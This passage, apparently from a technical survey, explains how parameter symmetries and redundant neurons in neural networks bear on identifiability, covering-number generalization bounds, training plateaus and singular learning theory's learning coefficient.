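This involves matrices, which can be decomposed in many ways. Rotating two perpendicular weight vectors together by 45 degrees can leave the output unchanged, as in the earlier example $x^2+y^2$. So whether accurate prediction requires the right weights depends on both the activation and the data.

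### Nearly equal functions with distant weights

If the outputs are noisy, we can recover only an approximation of the function. This approximately determines the weights only if all networks that compute nearly the same function have nearly the same weights, up to trivial symmetries. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues call this property inverse stability. It is stronger than identifiability, which concerns only networks that compute exactly the same function.

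A pair of ReLU neurons shows how inverse stability can fail. The network

$$r_h(x)=\frac1h\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+h)-\frac1h\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

rises from 0 to 1 between $-h$ and 0 and is constant elsewhere. With $h=0.01$ the path products from input to output are 100 and −100, and with $h=0.001$ they are 1,000 and −1,000. Since rescaling does not change path products, the difference between the two networks is real. But their outputs differ only between −0.01 and 0, which is 0.5% of the interval from −1 to 1. A sample of 100 random inputs from that interval misses the difference entirely with probability 61%.

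For $h=0.01$, a sample can pass the rank test only if at least two of its inputs fall between −0.01 and 0. Even then, the recovered weights are sensitive to noise. If the two inputs are 0.005 apart, an error of 0.1 in one output changes the estimated slope by 20, when the true slope is 100. The rank test does not detect this sensitivity because it checks only whether the solution is locally unique.

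In 2019, Dennis Elbrächter, Julius Berner and Philipp Grohs described several ways in which inverse stability fails for ReLU networks. They also proved that it holds for networks with one hidden layer, under certain restrictions on the parameters, if the functions have similar slopes as well as similar values. Similar values alone are not enough because the slopes can still be very different, as with the two ramps, whose slopes are 100 and 1,000. The theorem requires knowing the function throughout a region, and estimating slopes from noisy outputs magnifies the noise.

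The pairs of nearly identical tanh neurons described earlier have the same problem even when we compare the functions at every input. Exact outputs would determine their weights up to trivial symmetries, but if we measure the outputs with errors of 0.005, we may not be able to distinguish outgoing weights of 100 from those of 1,000.

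## Effective parameter counts and generalization bounds

A network overfits when it matches the noise in its training examples and then predicts new ones badly. Whether it can do this depends on which functions its architecture can compute. Different weights that compute the same function fit the data equally well, so having more of them doesn't increase the risk of overfitting. For instance, $f(x)=w_1w_2x$ has two parameters, but like $f(x)=wx$ it can compute only lines through the origin. Many bounds on overfitting nevertheless grow with the number of parameters. Merging equivalent weights might bring these bounds closer to the errors that large networks actually make.

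### Functional dimension

The simplest correction counts directions instead of parameters. Choose a finite set $X$ of inputs and form the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the derivatives of the outputs at those inputs with respect to all the parameters. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change these outputs. The functional dimension at a parameter $\theta$, which *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* introduced, is the largest rank that any finite set of inputs gives. The functional dimension of an architecture is the largest value over all parameters,

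$$\max_{\theta,\,X}\ \operatorname{rank}\frac{\partial f_\theta(X)}{\partial\theta}.$$

For $f(x)=w_1w_2x$, the row for input $x$ is $(w_2x,\ w_1x)$. All rows are multiples of $(w_2,w_1)$, so the rank is 1, or 0 if both weights are zero.

Rescaling limits the functional dimension of a ReLU network to at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. Grillo and Montúfar's 2026 theorem on identifiable parameters implies that nearly all ReLU architectures reach this limit. If the functional dimension were lower throughout the open set of identifiable parameters, the weights could change in some way other than rescaling without changing the function, which identifiability rules out.

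Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, checked the count numerically. One of their networks had four inputs, 112 hidden neurons in four layers and 2,817 parameters. With ReLU, the rank was $2{,}817-112=2{,}705$ in all five random draws. With an activation that is linear between −1 and 1 and constant elsewhere, rescaling no longer preserves the function, and the rank was the full 2,817. In convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions of an image, the rank was below the parameter count by one for each channel, because positions in a channel share one scale.

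Deng and colleagues had adjusted the weights beforehand so that neurons were on for some inputs in the sample and off for others. Without this step, the rank at a particular parameter setting can be much lower, as it was in most of the randomly initialized deep networks described earlier. A network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden ReLU neurons and one output has 1,201 parameters, because each hidden neuron has ten incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight, and the output has a bias. The functional dimension of this architecture is 1,101. If all inputs come from a bounded region where one neuron is always off, that neuron's 12 parameters have no effect, and the dimension falls by 11 because rescaling had already made one of the 12 redundant. If all 100 neurons are always on in the region, the function is linear plus a constant, and the dimension is only 11.

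### Capacity near a single network

Since the dimension varies, two networks with the same architecture might differ in how easily they overfit. Grigsby and Lindsey (2024) studied this for ReLU networks with one output in *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*. They proved that, for a fixed set of training inputs and near almost every setting of the parameters, the parameter space splits into directions that change the outputs on those inputs and directions that change none of them. The number of independent directions of the first kind is the rank of the Jacobian on the training inputs, so it cannot exceed the number of inputs. With 500 training inputs, the network with 1,201 parameters has at least 701 independent directions that leave every training output unchanged. These directions can still change the outputs at new inputs, so a low rank on the training set does not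 by itself limit the test error.

To measure capacity more directly, Grigsby and Lindsey adapted the classical pseudodimension. The pseudodimension of a class of functions is the largest $m$ for which some $m$ inputs can each be assigned a threshold so that functions in the class produce all $2^m$ patterns of outputs above and below the thresholds. Their persistent pseudodimension uses a given network's own outputs as the thresholds and considers only arbitrarily small changes to its weights.

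The persistent pseudodimension is at least the functional dimension for almost all parameters. If the Jacobian on $m$ inputs has rank $m$, small weight changes can move the $m$ outputs up or down in every combination. Grigsby and Lindsey also proved an upper bound, which rests on fixed linear relations between outputs. For example, if the sum of two outputs stays constant under every small weight change, the two outputs cannot both rise. They conjecture that the persistent pseudodimension equals the functional dimension for almost all parameters.

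Most existing generalization bounds apply to all networks of an architecture at once. Some researchers hope to derive bounds that differ from one network to another, but have not yet done so. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the activation patterns determine the local dimension, but describes the formal link between this dimension and generalization as missing.

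### Covering numbers

Such bounds need a way to count functions, but even the smallest network can compute infinitely many. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ of a class is the smallest number of its functions needed so that every function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of one of them at every input.

For $f(x)=wx$ with $w$ between −1 and 1 and $x$ between 0 and 1, the covering number at $\varepsilon=0.01$ is 100, because each chosen slope covers an interval of slopes of length 0.02. The network $w_1w_2x$ with both weights between −1 and 1 computes the same functions, so its covering number is also 100. A grid on the two weights, fine enough that rounding each weight changes the output by at most 0.005, needs $200\times200=40{,}000$ points. This is an upper bound on the covering number, but it counts the same functions many times.

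To see how the covering number affects the amount of data needed, take a single function chosen before seeing the data, and a loss between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its average loss on $n$ random examples is more than $t$ below its expected loss is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. For $N$ functions, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most $Ne^{-2nt^2}$. Training may choose any network in the class, but each one is within $\varepsilon$ of one of these $N$ functions. If changing an output by $\varepsilon$ changes the loss by at most $\varepsilon$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected loss of every network exceeds its training loss by at most $t+2\varepsilon$, provided that

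$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln N(\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

The number of parameters affects the bound through the size of the grid. The grid has on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ values for each of the $S$ parameters, so it has on the order of $\varepsilon^{-S}$ points, and the main part of $\ln N$ is $S\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. More refined arguments improve the dependence on $t$ in some settings, but they still use the logarithm of the covering number.

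### What 100! copies are worth

Shen used the reordering symmetry to shrink the grid. For a network with one hidden layer of $d$ neurons and all parameters between $-B$ and $B$, the argument has three steps:

1. Reorder the neurons so that their biases run from largest to smallest. This doesn't change the function, so the networks with sorted biases compute every function in the class.
2. Compare volumes. Each of the $d!$ possible orders of the biases takes up an equal share of the parameter space, so the sorted networks fill only $1/d!$ of it.
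3. Place the grid on this part alone, fine enough that rounding all the parameters changes the output by at most $\varepsilon$.

For a ReLU network with $k$ inputs, whose input vectors have length at most $R$, this gives

$$N(\varepsilon)\ \le\ \frac{1}{d!}\left(\frac{16B^2(R+1)\sqrt k\,d}{\varepsilon}\right)^{S}.$$

The volume comparison is slightly inexact because different biases can round to the same value. With 100 neurons, $B=R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the grid has about 250,000 values for each bias, and such ties raise the number of sorted grid points by only about 2%.

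In the example with 10 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, the number in parentheses is about a million. Its logarithm is 13.83, and multiplying by 1,201 gives 16,607. The resolution $\varepsilon$ contributes $1{,}201\ln 100\approx5{,}531$ of this, and the constants contribute the rest. Accounting for reorderings of the hidden neurons subtracts $\ln(100!)\approx364$, which is 6.6% of the resolution term and 2.2% of the total.

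Dividing the covering number by $d!$ reduces the required number of examples only slightly, because the sample size depends on the logarithm of the covering number, and $\ln(d!)$ grows only slightly faster than $d$. In our example, the bound on the covering number is about $10^{7212}$ without the factorial, and dividing by $100!\approx10^{158}$ leaves $10^{7054}$. For a gap of $t=0.1$ and 95% confidence, the required number of examples falls from about 830,000 to about 812,000. Shen correctly points out that the factorial for 128 neurons far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, but that comparison doesn't show how much the factorial reduces the sample size.

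Shen's bound does not use rescaling. Deng and colleagues added it by rescaling each hidden neuron until one of its parameters reaches a fixed limit. That parameter no longer needs covering, so the exponent, which was the number of parameters, drops by the number of hidden neurons. The table shows the effect on the resolution term in the example.

| Symmetries removed | Resolution term at $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
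|---|---|
| None | $1{,}201\ln100\approx5{,}531$ |
| Rescaling | $1{,}101\ln100\approx5{,}070$ |
| Rescaling and reordering | $1{,}101\ln100-\ln(100!)\approx4{,}707$ |

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the saving from rescaling grows in proportion to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, while the saving from reordering stays at 364. But with Deng and colleagues' explicit constants included, the logarithm of the full bound is about 18,100, which is larger than Shen's 16,243 even though its exponent is smaller. In this example, the newer bound is tighter only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $10^{-10}$.

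Deng and colleagues' main advance was to prove lower bounds with the same exponent, for ReLU networks of any depth whose hidden layers have width at least two. Further symmetries therefore cannot lower the exponent. Parts of parameter space with hidden symmetries may have a lower functional dimension, but at fine resolution the parts with the highest dimension determine how fast the covering number grows. For one hidden layer, the factor $1/d!$ also appears in the lower bound. For deeper networks, they prove this only under the assumption that almost all parameters with full functional dimension are identifiable among themselves. It is an open question which deep architectures satisfy this condition.

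### Does symmetry explain why large networks generalize?

Zhao and colleagues propose parameter symmetry as a new way to understand generalization and model complexity, and Shen suggests that the covering bound may help explain why overparameterized networks work. But the relative savings from symmetry shrink as networks get wider. In a deep network with constant width $W$, rescaling reduces the exponent by a fraction of about $1/(W+1)$. Deng and colleagues describe the savings from both symmetries as lower-order corrections in wide networks.

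These corrections are far too small to explain why ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, generalizes. Even without the constants, $\ln N$ at $\varepsilon=0.01$ is about 54 million. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the sample-size formula gives a gap of $t\approx\sqrt{54{,}000{,}000/100{,}000}\approx23$. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out. To bring $t$ below 1, symmetries would have to remove about 99.8% of the logarithm. In the network's widest layers, which have 512 channels with 4,608 incoming weights per channel, rescaling and reordering each remove at most about 0.02%. Shen acknowledges that all these bounds grow with the number of parameters and can be vacuous for very large networks.

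Better counting of equivalent weights cannot close this gap, because for some functions in the class the effective parameter count really does determine how much data is needed. Deng and colleagues proved this for regression with Gaussian noise. When the number of examples $n$ is large, the worst-case average squared error of any learning method is at least about

$$\frac{\text{noise variance}\times(\text{parameters}-\text{hidden neurons})}{n}.$$

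With 1,101 effective parameters and a noise variance of 1, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 110,000 examples for the hardest functions in the class. If a network needs far fewer, the reason must be something this bound leaves out, such as a simpler target function or a training method that favors some functions over others.

Some recent work removes symmetries from bounds that do depend on the outcome of training. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error of networks whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution $Q$, chosen after seeing the data. The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $Q$ from $P$, a distribution chosen before seeing the data. This divergence measures how much the two differ. Aladrah and Anselmi (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds on Quotient Parameter Spaces*, proved that merging weights that compute the same function leaves the errors unchanged and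 never increases the divergence. The reduction is the part of the divergence that comes from how $P$ and $Q$ spread their probability within each merged set. If $P$ treats all orders of 100 neurons alike and $Q$ uses only one of them, merging the reordered copies reduces the divergence by exactly $\ln(100!)$, or about 364, as before.

Aladrah and Anselmi also report a bound that was 21.40% lower on average in a small regression experiment. The gain came from choosing $P$ to take account of the geometry of the equivalent weights, not from merging them, since both of the bounds compared already treated equivalent weights as one. The same choice helped less in an experiment with the query and key matrices of attention, where the gain depended on the scale of $P$.

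Another approach uses flatness, which describes how slowly the training loss rises as the weights move away from a solution. Ordinary measures of flatness change when we rescale a neuron, even though the network's function stays the same. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, defines a measure that rescaling does not affect and combines it with a separate assumption about local covering numbers to derive generalization bounds.

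Bounds that come closer to observed errors replace the parameter count with measurements of what the network has learned. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the active features inside a language model, which number on the order of 10,000. For Gemma-2B, which has about two billion parameters, it bounds the loss at 13.60 bits, below the 17.97 bits of random guessing but about twice the measured loss of 6.43. For GPT-2 Small, the bound is 14.84 bits with 200,000 calibration samples, below the 15.62 bits of random guessing, but with 32,000 samples it rises to 20.11 and becomes vacuous.

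Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, obtained much tighter bounds for image classifiers. They hold out a fifth of the training data, train on the rest, and classify each held-out image by its nearest neighbors in the network's last hidden layer. Their bound adds up three measured rates, each with an allowance for sampling error:

- how often the nearest-neighbor classifier is wrong;
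- how often it disagrees with the network;
- how often that network disagrees with one trained on all the data.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the bound is within 8 percentage points of the test error. For the larger ResNet-50, it guarantees an error of at most 12.4%. The bounds are this tight largely because they are calculated from errors on held-out data, so they show that a network generalizes without explaining why.

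Using only a nearest-neighbor classifier on the last hidden layer, Göring and colleagues obtained an error bound of 20.1% on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 trained on other images, and 65.8% for the same architecture with random weights. When they deliberately destroyed the grouping of similar images by class in a network's hidden layer, the network still classified all its training images correctly but no longer generalized. Every network of a given architecture has the same reordering and rescaling symmetries, whether or not it generalizes, so these symmetries cannot account for the differences.

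## Redundant neurons and the speed of learning

Redundant neurons can favor some functions over others, unlike the trivial symmetries, which apply to every setting of a network's weights. When a network has more neurons than a function needs, many additional settings of its weights compute that function, and simpler functions leave more neurons to spare. This redundancy affects both how long training takes and how fast the error falls as the number of examples grows.

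### Splitting a neuron in two

Suppose that the target function is $2\tanh(x)$ and the network has two hidden neurons and no biases:

$$f(x)=v_1\tanh(w_1x)+v_2\tanh(w_2x).$$

If $w_1=w_2=1$, the network computes $(v_1+v_2)\tanh(x)$, so every point $(v_1,v_2)$ on the line $v_1+v_2=2$ gives the target, including $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(5,-3)$. On other lines of solutions, the first neuron computes $2\tanh(x)$ by itself, and the second has either an outgoing weight of zero and any incoming weight, or an incoming weight of zero and any outgoing weight.

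Because these lines meet, we can swap the two neurons continuously. We start with $v_1=2$, $w_1=1$ and $v_2=w_2=0$. First we raise $w_2$ to 1, which doesn't change the function because $v_2=0$. Then we move along the line $v_1+v_2=2$ until $v_1=0$ and $v_2=2$, and finally we lower $w_1$ to 0. The neurons have now swapped weights, and the network computed $2\tanh(x)$ throughout. In an irreducible tanh network, no such path connects the different orders of the neurons.

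*Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) describes the pieces of the fiber for a tanh network with biases and one surplus neuron. With $L$ inputs, a surplus neuron with zero outgoing weight gives a flat piece of dimension $L+1$. A neuron with constant output gives a two-dimensional curved surface, because the output bias can cancel the constant. Splitting a neuron gives a line.

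Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that, in deeper networks, one extra neuron in each hidden layer is enough to connect all the reordered copies of a minimal network. They assume that the minimal network is unique up to reordering. For one hidden layer, they also counted the flat pieces of the fiber. If a function needs three neurons, its fiber in a network with four has 60 pieces. In 24 of them, one neuron has zero outgoing weight, and in the other 36, two neurons have the same incoming weights.

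For certain smooth activations without a sign-flip symmetry, these pieces make up the whole fiber. Şimşek and colleagues checked this by training 50 students with ten hidden neurons each on a teacher with four. All 50 reached a loss below $10^{-16}$. Each of their 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of a teacher neuron or part of a group with identical incoming weights whose outgoing weights summed to zero. Thirty-four of these groups consisted of a single neuron with zero outgoing weight.

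For tanh networks with one hidden layer, *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) completely describes the fibers that Sussmann's theorem leaves out. Its algorithm merges or removes redundant neurons, then flips signs to make the incoming weights positive, and then sorts the neurons. Two networks compute the same function exactly when the algorithm returns the same result for both. Running the steps in reverse produces every member of the fiber.

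If a network has any redundant neuron, its whole fiber is connected, including the sign-flipped copies. For example, an irreducible network with ten tanh neurons has 3.7 billion isolated copies, and adding an eleventh neuron connects them all. With one spare neuron as temporary storage, swapping two others can take nine straight segments. If at least half the neurons are spare, many swaps can happen at once, and seven segments are enough to connect any two members of the fiber.

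### Plateaus in training

Redundancy can also slow training before the network reaches its target. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has reached its lowest possible loss but still makes errors. Splitting its neuron into two copies gives a line of two-neuron networks that compute the same function. Fukumizu and Amari proved that the gradient of the loss is zero all along this line, because each copy's gradient is proportional to that of the original neuron, which was already zero.

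Under some conditions, part of such a line consists of local minima and the rest of saddle points, from which the loss can still fall. The local minima may, for example, be the points where the two outgoing weights have the same sign. Training that updates the weights after each example then drifts at random along the flat segment until it reaches the saddle points and escapes. The error hardly changes during this drift, so the training curve has a plateau. Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara (2020) found that noise can also attract training to such degenerate weights, which makes learning much slower than without noise.

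Şimşek and colleagues compared the number of these critical pieces with the number of pieces in the target's fiber. For a target that needs 30 neurons and a network that has 31, their formulas give 6.6 times as many critical pieces as fiber pieces for each isolated best-fitting network with 29 neurons. When the network has 300 neurons, there is less than one critical piece for every 26,000 fiber pieces. The counts don't show how strongly each piece attracts training, but experiments follow the same pattern. In their tests with a four-neuron teacher, students with five neurons reached zero loss from only some of 50 starting points, while students with 45 neurons did so consistently.

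The effect of surplus neurons also depends on their type. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (2019) shows that if a ReLU network is at a minimum, adding neurons that are off at every training input leaves it at a minimum, with flat directions for all the new weights. Adding copies of active ReLU neurons can instead produce saddle points.

### Why the usual error formulas fail

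The usual standard errors require the inverse of the information matrix, but the matrix loses rank and has no inverse wherever the weights can move along a line without changing the function. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, illustrate this with a single tanh neuron. With one input, it computes

$$f(x)=a\tanh(bx),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}=\tanh(bx),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial b}=\frac{ax}{\cosh^2(bx)}.$$

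For most values of the weights, the two derivatives are linearly independent functions of $x$, so the matrix has rank 2. The derivative with respect to $b$ vanishes if $a=0$, and the derivative with respect to $a$ vanishes if $b=0$. The rank is therefore 1 if exactly one weight is zero and 0 if both are.

By the Cramér–Rao theorem, the covariance matrix of an unbiased estimate from $n$ examples is at least $1/n$ times the inverse of the information matrix. In regular models, the maximum-likelihood estimate, which makes the observed data most probable, reaches this lower bound as $n$ grows. For a fixed $b$, the resulting standard error of $b$ is proportional to $1/|a|$, so it grows without limit as $a$ approaches zero. The formula is undefined at $a=0$.

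Near such points, maximum-likelihood estimates do not become normally distributed even with unlimited data. This undermines AIC and BIC, two common formulas for choosing a model's size that penalize the number of parameters. Amari and colleagues credit Hagiwara, Toda and Usui with being the first, in 1993, to trace AIC's poor performance in choosing network sizes to these singularities.

If rescaling is the only redundancy, fixing one nonzero weight per neuron makes the matrix invertible again. This doesn't work for $a\tanh(bx)$ because the number of redundant directions changes from point to point.

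### The learning coefficient of a single neuron

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes Bayesian learning at these points. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over the weights. It multiplies the prior density of each setting of the weights by the probability that setting gives the data. The result, once normalized, is the posterior, and the learner predicts by averaging over it.

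Let the true function be zero, so that the data are pure noise with variance 1. The expected loss of $a\tanh(bx)$ exceeds the lowest possible value by

$$K(a,b)=\tfrac12\,a^2\,\mathbb E\big[\tanh^2(bx)\big],$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over inputs. The fiber is the set where $K=0$. It consists of the two lines $a=0$ and $b=0$, which cross at the origin.

After $n$ examples, the posterior is concentrated roughly on weights with $K$ below $1/n$. The more of the prior's volume lies there, the less the data have to narrow down the weights. For small weights, $K$ behaves like a constant times $a^2b^2$. In the square where both weights are between −1 and 1, the share of the area with $a^2b^2<\varepsilon$ is

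$$\sqrt\varepsilon\,\big(1+\tfrac12\ln(1/\varepsilon)\big),$$

which is 5.6% for $\varepsilon=0.0001$. In a regular model with $K=a^2+b^2$, the share is $\pi\varepsilon/4$, or 0.008%. In general, the volume shrinks like $\varepsilon^\lambda\,(\ln(1/\varepsilon))^{m-1}$. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, also called the real log canonical threshold, and $m$ is its multiplicity. Here $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=2$, while the regular model has $\lambda=1$ and $m=1$.

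The two numbers determine how well a Bayesian model explains its data. The main formula, as given by Watanabe (2024) in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, is

$$\mathbb E[F_n]=nL_0+\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n+O(1).$$

- $F_n$ is the free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all $n$ examples, averaged over the prior. Lower values are better.
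- $\mathbb E$ here averages over data sets of $n$ examples.
- $L_0$ is the lowest expected loss per example that any setting of the weights achieves.
- $\lambda$ and $m$ are the learning coefficient and its multiplicity at the best weights.
- $O(1)$ stands for terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows.

A regular model with $d$ parameters has $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$, which gives the BIC penalty $\tfrac d2\ln n$. With two parameters and 1,000 examples, this penalty is 6.9. For the single neuron when the true function is zero, $\lambda\ln n$ is only 3.5, and the multiplicity term subtracts 1.9 from that.

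Adding one more example raises the expected free energy by the expected loss on that example. For large $n$, this increase is about $L_0+\lambda/n$, so the Bayesian learner's expected error, meaning its loss beyond $L_0$, is about $\lambda/n$. For $a\tanh(bx)$, this error is $1/(2n)$ if the true function is zero, which is half the $1/n$ of a regular two-parameter model.

### Redundancy that depends on the target

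The previous section's $w_1w_2x$ also has a learning coefficient of ½, but not for the same reason. Rescaling makes one of its two parameters redundant whatever the target. The gain for $a\tanh(bx)$ depends on the target:

| Model | True function | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $wx$ | Any line through the origin | 1/2 | 1 |
| $w_1w_2x$ | $3x$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| $w_1w_2x$ | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| $a\tanh(bx)$ | $2\tanh(3x)$ | 1 | 1 |
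| $a\tanh(bx)$ | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |

Each smooth rescaling direction thus lowers $\lambda$ by ½ for almost every target. For the previous section's ReLU network, with 1,201 parameters and 100 hidden neurons, rescaling lowers $\lambda$ from 600.5 to 550.5 near a generic identifiable parameter. The lower value is half the functional dimension that Grillo and Montúfar established. Redundant neurons lower $\lambda$ only for targets that the network could represent with fewer neurons, so unlike rescaling, they can make simple functions easier to learn than complicated ones.

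The table also shows that a single line of equivalent weights, with $K=a^2$, is enough to halve $\lambda$ to ½. A second line crossing the first raises $m$ from 1 to 2, which affects only the $\ln\ln n$ term.

With more neurons, singularities can reduce $\lambda$ itself below what the dimension of the fiber would suggest. Take $\sum_{h=1}^H a_h\tanh(b_hx)$, again with a true function of zero. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe showed in 2005 that

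$$\lambda=\frac{H+k^2+k}{4k+2},$$

where $k$ is the largest whole number not above $\sqrt H$. With 100 neurons, $\lambda$ is 5. Half the parameter count is 100. The fiber has dimension 100, and if the loss grew quadratically in the other 100 directions, $\lambda$ would be 50. The rest of the reduction comes from points like $b=0$, near which every neuron's output is almost a multiple of $x$ and the network depends mainly on a few sums, such as $\sum_h a_hb_h$ and $\sum_h a_hb_h^3$.

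### When more trainable weights lower the error

Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, used this effect to compare a network in which both layers learn with one in which the first layer keeps its random weights. When the true function is zero, a network with a fixed first layer, $H$ hidden neurons and $N$ outputs has an expected error of about $HN/(2n)$. With one input, one output and 100 hidden neurons, that is $50/n$, compared with $5/n$ when both layers learn. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, it is about $500{,}000/n$, compared with at most about $13{,}737/n$ when both layers learn, even though training both layers doubles the number of trainable weights.

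The advantage has not been established for every shape of network. With many inputs and a single output, Watanabe's upper bound on the trained network's error is no smaller than the fixed network's error. The comparison covers only the error from surplus neurons, because a target of zero needs no neurons. For other targets, the neurons in use add further error, as does any part of the target that the network cannot represent.

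The large differences also require enormous amounts of data. In Watanabe's derivation, the fixed-layer error is roughly

$$\frac N2\sum_{h=1}^H\frac{\nu_h}{n\nu_h+1},$$

where the $\nu_h$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of average products of the neurons' outputs. An eigenvalue adds its full share of $1/n$ to the sum only when $n\nu_h$ is much larger than 1. With one input between −1 and 1 and first-layer weights no larger than 3 in size, polynomials with 20 terms approximate the outputs of all 100 neurons to within a few billionths. All but the 20 largest eigenvalues are then below $10^{-15}$. Even with a trillion examples, the fixed-layer error is therefore at most about $10/n$, not $50/n$.

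At intermediate sample sizes, the posterior can also jump from one region of the weights to another. Watanabe's 2024 review approximates the free energy by the smallest value of $nL_k+\lambda_k\ln n$ over the regions $k$, where $L_k$ is the lowest expected loss in the region and $\lambda_k$ its learning coefficient. Suppose the true function is a weak signal $a\tanh(bx)$ with an average square of 0.001. Near the two lines where the neuron's output is zero, the expected loss is higher by 0.0005 per example, but the learning coefficient is ½ instead of 1. Ignoring smaller terms, the two regions have equal free energy when $0.0005\,n=\tfrac12\ln n$, at about 9,000 examples. Below that number the posterior concentrates near the zero function, and above it the posterior moves to the true neuron. Watanabe calls such a jump a phase transition.

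### Estimating the coefficient in trained networks

No formula gives $\lambda$ for a trained language model, so researchers estimate a local version at the trained weights $w^*$. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the estimator that it uses for transformers:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb E\big[L_n(w)\big]-L_n(w^*)\Big).$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples, and the average is over weights $w$ drawn from a distribution proportional to

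$$\exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(w)-\tfrac\gamma2\|w-w^*\|^2\Big).$$

$\beta$ sets how strongly the loss restricts the samples, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the distribution holds them near $w^*$. The estimator measures the average rise in loss over random samples close to the trained weights. With ten ordinary directions, $n\beta=1{,}000$ and a negligible $\gamma$, the average rise is 0.005, which gives $\hat\lambda=5$, or half the number of directions. Directions that leave the loss unchanged add nothing to $\hat\lambda$.

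The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes noisy gradient steps on small batches of data. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that researchers have applied this method to large networks, and that changes in the estimate during training coincide with qualitative changes in the networks' behavior. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) explains the approach as treating the neighborhood of each point in training as its own small Bayesian model.

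The settings can affect the result considerably. If the loss rises by $\tfrac h2u^2$ at distance $u$ along some direction, that direction adds

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

to the estimate. With $n\beta=1{,}000$ and $\gamma=100$, a direction with $h=0.1$ adds 0.25 instead of 0.5, and one with $h=0.001$ adds only 0.005. The estimate can therefore make a direction that does affect the function look redundant.

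Even perfect sampling leaves a bias at singular points. For the loss $a^2b^2$ on the square from −1 to 1, with no $\gamma$ term, the estimate at the origin is about

$$\frac12-\frac1{\ln(n\beta)+1.96}.$$

This is 0.39 for $n\beta=1{,}000$ and 0.44 for a million, while the true value is 0.5. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that a larger $n\beta$ reduces the bias but makes the sampler move less, so the estimate becomes noisier. If $n\beta$ is too small, the samples may move to a different solution.

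SGLD is also not guaranteed to reach the intended distribution, as *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) had to tune it to keep the estimates numerically stable. Estimates can be checked against exact values, which the algorithm in *Exact Algebraic Computation* computes for any polynomial loss in two variables. For networks with one hidden layer and analytic activations, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds that a correct estimate should not exceed. Neither the algorithm nor the bounds come close to covering a deep ReLU network or a transformer.

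### Does ordinary training gain anything?

The error formula $\lambda/n$ assumes Bayesian averaging over the weights, but ordinary training ends with a single setting of them. For a single neuron with true function zero, the expected error is $1/(2n)$ if we fix $b$ and choose only $a$ by maximum likelihood. If we also choose $b$, the error is larger because we pick the shape that best matches the noise. The Bayesian learner avoids this by averaging over shapes.

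Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, found a similar problem with gradient descent. In experiments, continued training strongly increased error on new data when networks had more hidden neurons than the true function needed. Surplus neurons can therefore be harmful under gradient descent even though they do little harm in Bayesian learning.

Noisy training may share some of the Bayesian preference. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies gradient descent with added noise near a set of weights with equally low loss. The noise pulls the weights toward the more singular parts of the set, where the loss is flat in more directions, and the pull grows without limit as the weights approach them. But the result requires an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks.

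The theory's other main limitation is that it describes what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity, and a large network may never have enough examples for $\lambda\ln n$ to dominate the bounded terms in the free energy. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) addresses this with bounds for finite samples, but they still apply to weights drawn from a posterior-like distribution, not to the single set of weights a training run produces.

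### Singular points and smaller networks

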